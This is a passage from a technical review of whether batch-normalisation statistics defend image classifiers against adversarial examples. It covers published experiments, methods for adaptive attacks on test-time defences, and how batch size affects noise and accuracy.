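Replacing only the statistics is a more direct test of the stored-statistics explanation. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) did this with a normally trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They passed adversarial images through the network to update its stored means and variances, then attacked the updated network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. They also tried retraining only the learned scales and shifts, γ and β, on adversarial images.

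| What they changed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Statistics only | 93.7 | 0.4 |
| Scales and shifts only | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| All weights, by adversarial training | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Correcting the statistics alone achieved almost nothing. The attack could have hidden a small benefit, but Walter and colleagues also found no improvement when the perturbations were limited to smaller sizes, and the network's loss on adversarial images hardly changed. Updating the statistics together with the scales and shifts did help. On average, this reduced the multipliers γ / √(σ² + c) applied to the channels, and Walter and colleagues infer that the network gained robustness by switching off some of its fragile features. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that separate scales and shifts matter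 more than separate statistics when a network trains on both clean and adversarial images.

Both studies used fixed replacement statistics, so the results count against the claim that wrong stored statistics cause the vulnerability, but they don't show that batch statistics are useless as a defence.

Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, based a defence on the idea that attacks corrupt the statistics. A second network, trained beforehand on ImageNet, processes the same input and supplies cleaner means and variances to the main one. They computed their attacks through both networks together, so the results do not depend on transfer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 31.5%, compared with 0% without a defence and 51.6% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 87.5%, higher than the 83.3% with adversarial training. Their PGD attack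 took only five steps, and a longer one might have lowered accuracy further. The second network also supplies scales and shifts, and the main network trains with its help from the start, so the gain can't be credited to the statistics alone.

Evidence from adversarially trained networks is mixed. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation no longer affects robust accuracy when a network trains only on adversarial images. Either explanation could account for that, since such training discards fragile features and also fits the stored statistics to attacked images. Awais and colleagues measured a gain from batch statistics after adversarial training, but they had trained on both clean and adversarial images, so the stored statistics may not have fitted either kind exactly. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) tests a defence that also adjusts the scales and shifts during inference.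 It reports that updating the statistics helped normally trained networks but hurt adversarially trained ones.

The training-based explanations account well for why networks with batch normalisation start out more vulnerable, but not for why accuracy doubled when Awais and colleagues switched from stored to batch statistics, because the weights stayed the same. The batch statistics may have removed a shift that the attacked images shared, the attack may have targeted the stored-statistics mode and weakened when the mode changed, or both. Telling these effects apart requires an attack computed through the batch statistics.

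## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

An attack on batch statistics takes more care than an ordinary attack, because every change to an image also changes the mean and variance that normalise it. A tester who ignores this will probably build a weak attack, which makes the defence look better than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describe how to attack defences that adjust themselves at inference. The procedure below applies their methods to batch statistics.

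### Deciding what the attacker controls

The tester first decides whether the attacker can change one input in the batch or all of them. Batch statistics remove the shift that attacked images share when the whole batch is attacked, but they hardly reduce the shift in a single attacked image. A result for fully attacked batches therefore can't support a claim about a service where attackers send single requests that are batched with other users' requests.

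The tester must also decide what the attacker knows. Testers usually assume the attacker knows everything except what the defender generates at random after the attacker has acted, which Chen and colleagues call private randomness. With batch statistics, the other inputs in the batch, which the attacker doesn't know, serve as the private randomness. Not knowing them hinders the attacker little when the batch is large, because large random batches have nearly the same means and variances.

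### Computing the attack through the batch statistics

Suppose a channel has one activation per input, h₁ to h_N, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the layer outputs zᵢ = (hᵢ − μ) / s. If s and μ were fixed, raising hᵢ slightly would raise zᵢ at a rate of 1/s and leave the other outputs alone. With batch statistics, raising one activation moves every output. The rates are

effect of hᵢ on its own output: (1/s) · (1 − 1/N − zᵢ²/N)

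effect of hⱼ on another input's output zᵢ: −(1/s) · (1 + zᵢzⱼ)/N

The earlier batch of 2, 4, 4 and 10 has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. Raising the first activation raises its own output at a rate of 0.17, half the 0.33 that an attacker would calculate by treating the statistics as constants. Raising the last activation also raises the first output, at a rate of 0.06, but the same attacker would calculate a rate of zero.

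In a batch of 128, the first rate is usually within a few per cent of 1/s, so an attacker who controls only one image can treat the statistics as constants and lose little. This doesn't hold for an attacker who controls the whole batch, because the small effects add up. For any output, the N rates sum to zero, so moving every activation by the same amount doesn't change the output. An attacker who treats the statistics as frozen may use much of the allowance on shared shifts that the layer will remove. Computing gradients through the batch statistics lets the attacker use it on changes that the layer doesn't remove.

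The effect on other inputs is large enough to exploit. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that uses these same gradients to alter some images in a batch and change the network's answer for others. Blending the statistics multiplies the terms in 1/N by 1 − w, which shrinks them but does not eliminate them.

In PyTorch's training mode, gradients pass through the batch statistics, but the running averages also keep updating. After a 100-step attack at the default momentum, those averages come almost entirely from attacked images, so any comparison with stored statistics needs a separate copy of the network.

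The other detail is how the software combines the losses of the images in a batch. PyTorch and TensorFlow average them by default, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. Very small gradients lose precision on a computer, so this division can weaken FGSM and PGD even though both rescale the gradient before using it. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum attacked four pretrained ImageNet classifiers in batches of 1 to 128. In the worst case, PGD's success rate against InceptionV3 fell from 94.5% with single images to 85.5% with batches of 128. Adding the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect without extra computation. A tester who compares batch sizes without this correction could wrongly attribute the drop in attack success to the defence.

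### Transfer attacks, random companions and ordering

The tester should also compute attacks on the stored-statistics network and submit them to the defended one. These attacks take little compute, and they can succeed when gradients computed through the defence are misleading. Croce and colleagues recommend also computing attacks on other networks.

Testing a defence on AutoAttack images transferred from another network can overstate its robustness. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to cause an error on the source network, so if that network is fairly robust, many of the transferred images are clean. AutoAttack also stops once the source network makes an error, so a slight change to the network can restore the right answer. Croce and colleagues tested a defence that adds an extra layer to an adversarially trained network. The network alone had 53.9% robust accuracy. With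 the extra layer, it scored 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images, but only 52.2% when they transferred the most damaging version of every image, including those that had failed to cause an error on the source network.

An attacker who controls one image and can't choose its companions needs a change that works in whatever batch the image lands in. The tester draws many random sets of companions and looks for the change δ that solves

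maximise over δ: the average, over random companions, of L for x + δ processed with them

This method is called expectation over transformation. The tester should use companions that resemble the service's real traffic and score the result with a fresh set. Otherwise the attack may depend on particular companions that the attacker would not meet in practice.

The attacker may also be able to choose which inputs share a batch. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier tests sent inputs in their natural order, which favours the defence. An attacker who can collect many inputs before sending any could group them to do the most harm. Against batch statistics, the obvious choice is to group them by class, since single-class batches lowered the accuracy of Vianna and colleagues' network by 75 points without any attack on the pixels.

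### Keeping the strongest result

An input counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the test. Croce and colleagues applied this standard to a defence that adjusts each image before the network classifies it. An adversarially trained network scored 45.0% without the defence. With it, the network scored 54.1% on attacks transferred from the undefended version and 45.8% on attacks computed through a shortened form of the defence. It classified 45.2% of images correctly under both, so testing with transfer attacks alone would have shown a gain of 9 points instead of 0.2.

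With batch statistics, the strongest attacks on different images may come from different batches. Counting each image's worst result is the right way to test whether an attacker could make that image fail. To find how many images in one batch can fail together, the tester has to submit the strongest attacked version of each image as a single batch and score them again, because the other images in the new batch will change the statistics.

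Attacks that use only the network's outputs are a further check, because misleading gradients can't weaken them. One of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested had a published robust accuracy of 79.2%. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, cut this to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.

Finally, the tester compares the result with the accuracy of the same network using stored statistics, under the strongest attack on that version. A weak attack can only overstate accuracy. If the attack on the stored-statistics version is close to the strongest possible, the true gain from batch statistics is at most the measured gain, while a measured loss is probably real and may be an underestimate.

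### The dent study

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* contains the closest thing to this test for batch statistics alone. In it, Wang, Ju and colleagues present dent, a defence that uses batch statistics and also adjusts the scales γ and shifts β while it processes each batch. It chooses the adjustments that make the network more confident, by reducing the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

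H = −(the sum over classes of p · log p)

H is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The idea is that an attack pushes an image just across the boundary between classes, where the network is unsure, and that making it more confident moves the prediction away from the boundary. Dent discards its adjustments after each batch.

Wang and colleagues switched the two parts on and off separately, using a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They attacked with AutoAttack, limiting either the change to any one pixel or the total change. Because an ordinary network is easily fooled, they set much smaller limits for attacks on it than for attacks on the adversarially trained one. The table shows robust accuracy as a percentage.

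| What changes at inference | Ordinary, 1.5/255 per pixel | Ordinary, 0.2 in total | Adversarially trained, 8/255 per pixel | Adversarially trained, 0.5 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stored statistics) | 8.8 | 9.2 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Batch statistics | 11.7 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| Scales and shifts | 16.8 | 16.2 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Both | 21.2 | 15.2 | 50.4 | 53.0 |

Batch statistics alone gained 2 to 3 points on the ordinary network and lost 2 to 3 on the adversarially trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may already give the right statistics for attacked images, in which case batch statistics only add noise.

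The gain on the ordinary network is far smaller than the 23.5 points that Awais and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Part of the difference is probably due to their weaker attack. Their PGD attack could change each pixel more than three times as much, yet it left 23.1% of images correctly classified with stored statistics, compared with 8.8% here. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a stronger attack would have lowered their accuracy with both stored and batch statistics, and perhaps removed most of the gap between the two.

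A simple blur raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy more than batch statistics did. When Wang and colleagues blurred every image by a fixed amount, robust accuracy under the per-pixel limit rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, although clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 86.2%. When dent also adjusted the amount of blur for each batch, robust accuracy was 45.4% and clean accuracy was 92.5%, at about 26 times the computation.

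### How the attack's target changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues also tested the full defence, without the blur, on attacks computed before dent made its adjustments. On the ordinary network with the per-pixel limit, dent scored 82.5% on these transferred attacks and 21.2% when AutoAttack targeted dent itself. With the limit on total change, it scored 81.6% and 15.2%, so in both cases the transfer test alone would greatly overstate dent's robustness.

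The paper calls the source of the transferred attacks the static model, but it probably used batch statistics already. Its accuracy under direct attack was 11.6% and 11.0% with ordinary training, and 42.0% and 44.1% with adversarial training. These figures are within 0.2 points of the batch-statistics row in the table, but differ from the stored-statistics row by up to 3.2 points. If the source did use batch statistics, changing only the scales and shifts was enough to spoil most of the attacks. AutoAttack stops as soon as the source network misclassifies an image, so many of the images would have been only just across the decision boundary, which would help to explain this result.

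On the adversarially trained network, attacks on dent itself did less harm than transferred attacks, which were computed without it. Dent's accuracy was 50.4% under the per-pixel limit and 53.0% under the total limit when attacked directly, compared with 50.0% and 50.2% under transferred attacks. An attack designed for the defence should do at least as much harm as a transferred one, so these results suggest that AutoAttack was not searching well through dent's adjustments.

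### One attacked image among clean ones

Because dent makes one set of adjustments for a whole batch, Wang and colleagues also tried batches that were only partly attacked. They used the adversarially trained network and measured accuracy on the attacked images alone. After ten adjustment steps, the results were:

| Share of the batch attacked | Dent with stored statistics (%) | Dent with batch statistics (%) |
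|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| 25% | 49.6 | 47.7 |
| 50% | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| 75% | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| 90% | 47.6 | 50.9 |

Batch statistics did worse than stored statistics when most of the batch was clean and better when most of it was attacked. This is consistent with batch statistics removing a shift that the attacked images share, because they remove more of it when more images have it. But the advantage should then be greatest when every image is attacked, and in the earlier table the gap in that case is only 0.5 points (50.4% with batch statistics and 49.9% with stored ones). The variation between experiments may be about as large as the effect.

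The most extreme mix was one attacked image with 15 clean ones. Dent classified 62.4% of the attacked images correctly with stored statistics and 54.9% with batch statistics. The network without dent managed only 43.8%, so the adjustments to scales and shifts seem to have worked even when the other images were clean. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean images already had confident predictions, so the attacked image determined the adjustments. Switching to batch statistics lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in this mix and by 6.6 points in batches of 16 where every image was attacked. At this batch size, then, it made little difference whether the other images were clean or attacked, and the drop probably came mostly from noise in the statistics.

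### Why the ImageNet results look better

Nandy and colleagues found that batch statistics raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. They tested two ResNet-50 networks on 2,000 ImageNet images with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy rose from 34.2% to 41.1% for the network trained against per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, and from 35.4% to 37.0% for the one trained against total changes of up to 3. Clean accuracy fell by 2.0 and 1.5 points, respectively.

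They recognised that the statistics would change as the images changed, and tried to allow for it. They made ten versions of the network, each using statistics from 500 images with random changes within the attack limit. They then ran PGD on the average of the ten versions' predictions.

Averaging over ten versions hardly strengthened the attack. For the network trained against per-pixel changes, accuracy was 41.5% with one version, 41.4% with five and 41.1% with ten. Nandy and colleagues explain that statistics from 500 images barely vary from one batch to the next, so the ten versions had almost the same gradients. Averaging accounts for not knowing which other images will be in the batch, which makes little difference when batches are that large.

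The attack had two larger flaws. It treated each version's statistics as constants, so some of its changes could be shared shifts that the layer would remove in an attacked batch. It also took those statistics from randomly altered images rather than attacked ones. By contrast, the PGD attack on the network with stored statistics was computed on the exact network under test. Part of the 6.9 points could therefore come from the attack being less accurate, and a modest improvement in the attack could erase the 1.6-point gain.

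Differences between the networks could also matter. Xie and Yuille looked at 20 channels of a ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial ImageNet images. The batch means matched the running means, but the variances differed. If Nandy and colleagues' networks had the same problem, batch statistics could have corrected a real error that the smaller CIFAR-10 network didn't have. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test is consistent with this. Dent raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy by at least 14 points under PGD and by at least 20 on clean images. Such a large gain without any attack suggests that the network was badly suited to the test images for some other reason. Wang and colleagues did not test batch statistics separately on ImageNet, so the gain may have come from the scales and shifts.

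The weaker attack seems the more likely main reason for the disagreement, because it bears directly on the supposed effect of batch statistics. Running PGD through the batch statistics of Nandy and colleagues' networks would show whether it is. Until someone does, the losses on CIFAR-10 are better evidence than the gains on ImageNet, because a weak attack would have made the losses look smaller and the gains look larger.

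### Attacking a defence that keeps changing

Batch statistics follow a fixed formula, so an attacker can differentiate through them. Dent's adjustments to the scales and shifts are harder to differentiate through, because they come from an optimisation that runs again whenever the images change. Chen and colleagues designed an attack for defences like Dent.

A natural approach is to let the defence adapt to the current images, attack the network that results, submit the new images, and repeat. The trouble is that the new images defeat the previous version of the network, while the defence answers them with another version. Greedy Model Space Attack, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, keeps all the versions produced so far and looks for images that defeat every one of them. In each round, the attacker

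1. runs PGD against all stored versions together, maximising either their average loss or the smallest loss among them;
2. gives the resulting images to the defence and stores the version of the network it produces.

At the end, the attacker keeps the set of images that did the most harm to the version produced in response to it.

Including the extra versions in the attack can greatly reduce a defence's accuracy. One of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 trains a new network using the unlabelled test images. Its accuracy was 60.5% under transferred PGD, 54.0% when they attacked only the latest version each time, and 5.5% under Greedy Model Space Attack.

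Against dent, they used the strongest published variant, which adjusts the scales and shifts separately for each image. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with seven adversarially trained networks, at a limit of 8/255. The averages over the seven networks are:

| Network and attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Without dent, AutoAttack | 51.1 |
| With dent, AutoAttack aimed at dent | 74.4 |
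| With dent, AutoAttack transferred from the network without dent | 57.0 |
| With dent, PGD transferred from the network without dent | 52.5 |
| With dent, Greedy Model Space Attack | 52.5 |
| With dent, Greedy Model Space Attack, attacker orders the inputs | 46.3 |

Dent's apparent gain of 23 points shrank to 1.4 on average and was below 3 for every network. Greedy Model Space Attack did no better than transferred PGD, so attacking many versions of the network was unnecessary here. The transferred attack worked because it made the network misclassify the images by a wide margin. For each image, Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times with different starting points and target classes, and kept the result that gave a wrong class the highest probability. Dent increases the network's confidence in whatever it already predicts, so it is unlikely to correct a prediction that is already confidently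 wrong.

When the attacker could choose the order of the inputs, dent made every network 2.5 to 7.7 points less robust than without the defence. The attacker altered up to 256 images, sorted them by class and sent them in batches of 128, so each batch contained only about half of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

This is indirect evidence about batch statistics. Chen and colleagues describe dent as updating only the scales and shifts, so batch statistics may have played no part in their tests. The harm from sorting could also arise because this variant of dent rewards the network for spreading its predictions evenly over all the classes in each batch, which pushes some predictions towards the wrong class when half the classes are absent. Batch statistics have a similar weakness, though. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021), a fuller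 account of Nandy and colleagues' work, notes that re-estimating the statistics typically takes many test images from one distribution, preferably covering several classes. An attacker who controls the order of the images can keep a batch from covering several classes.

### Nine other adaptive defences

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt either the image or the network at inference, and found that each had lower robust accuracy than published. The nine did not include dent or plain batch statistics.

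Five of the defences started from an adversarially trained network. Four of these lowered its robust accuracy, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth left it unchanged. The other four defences started from networks with 0% to 7.7% robust accuracy and raised it to between 3.7% and 33.7%, well short of what adversarial training achieves. Their published figures had been between 50% and 69.7%. Inference took between 2 and 518 times as long with the defences as without them.

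The CIFAR-10 results for batch statistics follow the same pattern, with a small gain for a fragile network and a loss for a robust one. Batch statistics need far less computation than most of these defences, but that doesn't help an operator whose network becomes less robust.

One of the nine defences repaired each image partly by contrasting it with others in the same batch, so Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter all 50 images. Robust accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the undefended network. To check whether controlling the whole batch had given the attacker an unfair advantage, they also built a version that hid the comparison images from the attacker. Even transferred attacks reduced this version's robust accuracy to the level of the undefended network.

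### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still differ on whether to attack the defence itself. *ATAC* (2025) presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tests it with two attacks designed against it. The attacker knows every component, including the threshold at which the defence starts to correct an image. One of the attacks deliberately triggers the correction while maximising the loss of the whole system. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also studies defences for CLIP but computes its attacks on the undefended model, assuming that attackers don't know about the defence. It calls this the standard evaluation setting for such defences.

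*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is closer to the batch-statistics defence. It adapts a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation to a stream of images in batches of 64, and varies the attacked share of each batch from 0% to 100%. It uses transfer attacks and leaves attacks through the adaptation process to future work, calling them a "substantially harder study". It also warns that misleading gradients can undermine such attacks.

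None of these papers repeats the 2021 dent ablation, which compared stored and batch statistics under an attack on each, with no other adjustments. That experiment is still the most direct evidence on batch statistics alone.

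## Choosing the batch size, and what happens at one

The mean and variance of a small batch are poor estimates of the values for all inputs, which adds noise to every output. Each input also makes up a large share of its own batch, so subtracting the batch mean removes part of the activation that later layers need. At a batch size of one, the subtraction can remove all the information about the input. Both problems shrink as the batch grows.

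### Noise and lost signal

Suppose a channel has one activation per input, and the activations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of N of them typically misses 0 by 1/√N. For an input with activation hᵢ, the layer computes

hᵢ − μ = (1 − 1/N) · hᵢ − (sum of the companions' activations) / N

The input therefore loses a fraction 1/N of its own activation and picks up noise of typical size √(N − 1)/N from its companions.

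| Batch size N | Typical error of the mean | Noise from companions | Share of own activation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 3.1% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2% |

In batches of about 8 or more inputs, nearly all of the error is noise from the other inputs in the batch. A batch of one has no other inputs, so all of the error comes from lost signal.

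Whether the error matters depends on the size of the shift that the defence is meant to remove. If an attack moves every activation in the batch by m standard deviations, stored statistics leave that shift in place, while batch statistics replace it with an error of about 1/√N. Batch statistics give the more accurate mean when

N > 1/m²

Two inputs are enough for the shift of 0.8 in the earlier example. A shift of 0.2 needs more than 25, a shift of 0.1 more than 100, and a shift of 0.05 more than 400. The shared part of a real attack is probably small, so the batch may have to be large before batch statistics help at all.

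This rule applies only when every input in the batch is attacked. When one input is attacked and the rest are clean, a smaller batch removes more of the attack's shift, but it also removes an equal fraction of that input's own signal, so no batch size gives an advantage.

The layer also has to estimate the standard deviation. For normally distributed activations, the typical error is about 1/√(2N) of the true value, or 25% with 8 inputs, 12.5% with 32 and 6% with 128. An error gives the whole channel too much or too little weight relative to the others.

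### Why positions help less than their number suggests

Batch statistics in a convolutional layer average over positions as well as inputs, so even one image supplies many activations. But these activations are not independent. A photograph of a lawn activates a channel for green almost everywhere, and after the first few green patches, the rest add little information about images in general.

In a simple model where any two positions in the same image have correlation ρ, and each image has P positions, the variance of the batch mean is

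(1/N) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/P]

With 14 × 14 = 196 positions and a correlation of 0.3, the term in square brackets is 0.304, so one image counts as about 3.3 independent samples instead of 196. The typical error of the mean is 0.55 for one image, 0.19 for 8, 0.10 for 32 and 0.05 for 128. Removing a shift of 0.2 takes about 8 images instead of 25, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 30 instead of 100. Larger images would barely help, because the correlation term doesn't shrink as P grows.

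A batch size of one probably harms deep layers more than earlier ones. Deep layers have fewer positions to average over (7 × 7 in the last stage of a ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet images), and their channels respond to what the picture shows, which tends to be similar across neighbouring positions.

To isolate the effect of noisy statistics, Wu and Johnson recomputed a trained ResNet-50's stored statistics from samples of different sizes. The network then classified different images, so none lost part of its own signal to the normalization. The ImageNet error rate was 23.5% with 10,000 images and 23.6% with 1,000, then rose to 24.0% and 28.1% with progressively smaller samples.

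Noise also builds up from layer to layer. In another experiment, Wu and Johnson averaged batch statistics over 10,000 images each time but varied the batch size. Averaging over so many images should cancel most of the noise within any one layer, but a network that had normalised over pairs of images in training still had an error rate of 34.4% with batches of 2, compared with 32.3% with batches of 10 and 32.0% with batches of 100 or more. Wu and Johnson explain that the small batches had already distorted the outputs of early layers, so the statistics for later layers came from the wrong activations.

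### One or two values per channel

The extreme cases arise when a channel has a single activation per input, as in a fully connected layer or after a network has averaged each channel over all positions. With one input, the batch mean equals the activation and the variance is 0. The formula then gives

y = γ · 0 / √c + β = β

With a batch size of one, the batch normalisation layer outputs the learned shift β for every input, whatever the input's activation was. If all the information in the network passes through this layer, the network gives the same answer to every input.

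An attack cannot change the output of a network that gives every image the same answer. With ten equally common classes, the network would have 10% accuracy on clean images and 10% under any attack. A tester who reported only how many answers the attack changed would report zero, making the defence look perfect.

PyTorch stops with an error if a layer has to compute batch statistics from one value per channel. Software without this check would return β and continue running. The check does not cover two values per channel, or one image with several positions, so most convolutional networks run on a single image without warning.

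In a batch of two, activations a and b have mean (a + b)/2 and standard deviation |a − b|/2. If c is negligible, normalization turns the larger activation into +1 and the smaller into −1, so the pair 2 and 4 gives the same result as the pair 2 and 400. The result shows only which activation was larger, so each input's value depends on the other input. An activation of 2 becomes −1 next to a 4 and +1 next to a 1.

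This also makes gradients misleading. A small change to either activation leaves the outputs at +1 and −1, so the gradient through the layer is almost zero and is of little use to FGSM and PGD. But a change just large enough to reverse the order of the activations flips both outputs. High accuracy under PGD at this batch size would therefore be weak evidence of robustness, and the tester should add an attack that needs only the network's outputs.

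Larger batches lose less information, but they still limit how far an input's normalised activations can be from zero. When each input contributes one value per channel, the limit for a batch of N is √(N − 1), which is 1.7 for a batch of 4, 2.6 for 8 and 11.3 for 128. If a channel responds to one image at 5 standard deviations above its usual mean, a batch of 8 reduces that response to roughly half or less.

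### One image in a convolutional network

When a convolutional layer processes a single image, it takes the mean and variance over that image's positions. This is the same calculation as instance normalisation, which computes separate statistics for every image. As *PSDNorm* (2025) explains, instance normalisation works identically in training and at test time and needs no running averages. A network trained with batch normalisation was not trained with per-image statistics, so its later weights rely on information that the layer now removes.

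Suppose a channel detects frog-like texture on a grid of four positions. One image gives activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and another gives 0, 0, 0 and 40. The layer normalises both to −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, which keeps the location of the texture but discards its strength. An image with a 3 at every position and an image with a 0 at every position both become four zeros.

This loss of information is awkward for image classifiers, which usually average each channel over all positions just before the final decision. When the layer normalises a channel over one image, the channel's average becomes β, whatever the image. Some information still gets through, because these networks normally set negative values to zero before averaging, and ResNets have shortcut connections that bypass some of the layers.

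Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that instance normalisation was designed for style transfer, where the aim is to remove an image's own contrast. They also trained networks with it from the start, and a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 83.2% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.0% for one with batch normalisation and stored statistics. On corrupted ImageNet images, instance normalisation did worse, with 34.4% against 40.2%. Single-image statistics can therefore work if the network has trained with them, at least on a simple dataset.

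Wu and Johnson found the same for very small batches. They trained a network on pairs, and its error rate fell by 6.5 points when they replaced recomputed stored statistics with batch statistics from random pairs. Its error rate was then less than 3 points above that of a network trained with a normal batch size, so much of the damage at small sizes comes from using a different size in training and at inference. Retraining for small batches would reduce that damage, though Wu and Johnson did not test adversarial inputs.

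A single request can also contain a usable batch, so a batch size of one request need not mean one value per channel. Some object detectors first propose hundreds of regions in an image and then classify each region, so the second stage has hundreds of inputs even when the user sends one picture. Wu and Johnson added batch normalisation to this stage of the detector Mask R-CNN and tested it on one image at a time. When the detector was trained with one image per processor, its detection score (average precision, out of 100) was 30.7 with stored statistics and 41.5 with statistics from the image's own regions. With two images per processor, the scores were 40.1 and 41.3. The test images were clean, and the gains come from matching training conditions.

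### Results under attack

There is little published evidence on how batch size affects performance under attack. Awais and colleagues write that with small inference batches the performance of batch normalisation "descends to zero", but they don't say whether the images were clean or attacked. A network that ignored its input would still classify about 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so either they were measuring accuracy under attack or "zero" is an exaggeration.

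Another experiment used a variant of the layer that subtracts the batch mean but divides by the batch's range (its largest activation minus its smallest) raised to the power 0.2, instead of by the standard deviation. This variant lost less accuracy in small batches, and replacing the batch mean with the stored mean removed most of the remaining loss. That suggests that errors in the mean do more harm than errors in the spread. But with such a small exponent, overestimating the range by a factor of two would change the output by only about 13%, so the variant was bound to tolerate errors in the range better than errors in the mean.

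*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* has the most detailed results. It tests dent, the defence that also adjusts scales and shifts, at batch sizes from 1 to 256. With stored statistics, dent kept its accuracy at every size and did slightly better with small batches. With batch statistics, its clean accuracy fell as batches got smaller, and its performance dropped quickly below about 10 images.

Dent's results on fully attacked batches suggest that the trouble can start at larger batch sizes. Batch statistics lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 6.6 points in batches of 16 but raised it by 0.5 in batches of 128. If the two experiments are comparable, batch statistics start to help that network at some size between 16 and 128. Small batches may also help dent's other adjustments, since it can fit them more closely to a few images, so part of the difference between the two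 modes could come from how those adjustments interact with the batch statistics.

Benz and colleagues replaced a network's stored statistics with statistics from a small set of adversarial images and found that robustness fell. They normally used 32 images, but they don't report the accuracy or the attack for this experiment. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because 32 images were enough for large gains on corrupted images. Benz and colleagues conclude that attacks and natural corruptions differ significantly.

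None of the studies reported here measures robust accuracy across a full range of batch sizes for batch statistics alone, under an attack computed through those statistics. The dent experiment comes closest, but it also includes the other adjustments. Computation is probably one obstacle. One defence that compares images within a batch took about 400 times as long as ordinary inference. Croce and colleagues re-tested it with batches of 50, whereas the original evaluation used 512. This difference makes it harder to tell how much of the drop in robust accuracy, from the published 63.8% to 58.4%, came from their stronger attack.

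### Results on natural corruptions

The evidence on noise, blur and similar corruptions is much clearer, and much more favourable to small batches. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, using an error score on which AlexNet, an older network, gets 100. With stored statistics, the score was 76.7. Batch statistics beat that score at a batch size of about 8 images, and most of the improvement came by 16 to 32. With very large batches, the score levelled off at 62.2. A single image helped only when they blended its statistics with the stored ones.

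Other test sets required larger batches. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, batch statistics needed more than 32 images to help. On ObjectNet, where the images differ from ImageNet in less uniform ways, they needed at least 64, and the gain was slight. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy with batch statistics approached but did not exceed accuracy with stored statistics as batches grew. These results match the rule N > 1/m², which implies that a smaller shared shift requires a larger batch and that no batch is large enough when there is no shift.

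Benz and colleagues found that estimating batch statistics from as few as two images could improve a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Accuracy passed 70% with 8 images and stopped improving noticeably after 32. So few images may have been enough partly because they took the statistics from a separate sample of noisy images and then fixed them. The images being classified therefore kept their full signal, whereas images that supply their own batch statistics lose some of it.

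Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) give exact figures for larger batches in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They tested a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on six kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10, each at two severities.

| Statistics | Batch size | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | any | 68.51 |
| Batch | 32 | 82.27 |
| Batch | 128 | 83.35 |
| Batch | 512 | 83.62 |

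Accuracy rose with batch size in all twelve combinations of corruption and severity. The gain from 32 to 128 images was 1.08 points and the gain from 128 to 512 was 0.27, exactly a quarter as much. This is the pattern to expect if the loss from noise is proportional to 1/N, the squared error of the mean:

accuracy ≈ 83.71 − 46/N

The formula predicts about 78% accuracy for a batch of 8, but this extrapolates from three measurements, and the real accuracy could well be lower because the lost signal also starts to matter.

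Batch statistics still reduced accuracy when the corruption was mild. In their main tests, with batches of 200, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that batch statistics were less accurate than stored statistics in 7 of 75 conditions. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast, on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. At the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 0.79 points.

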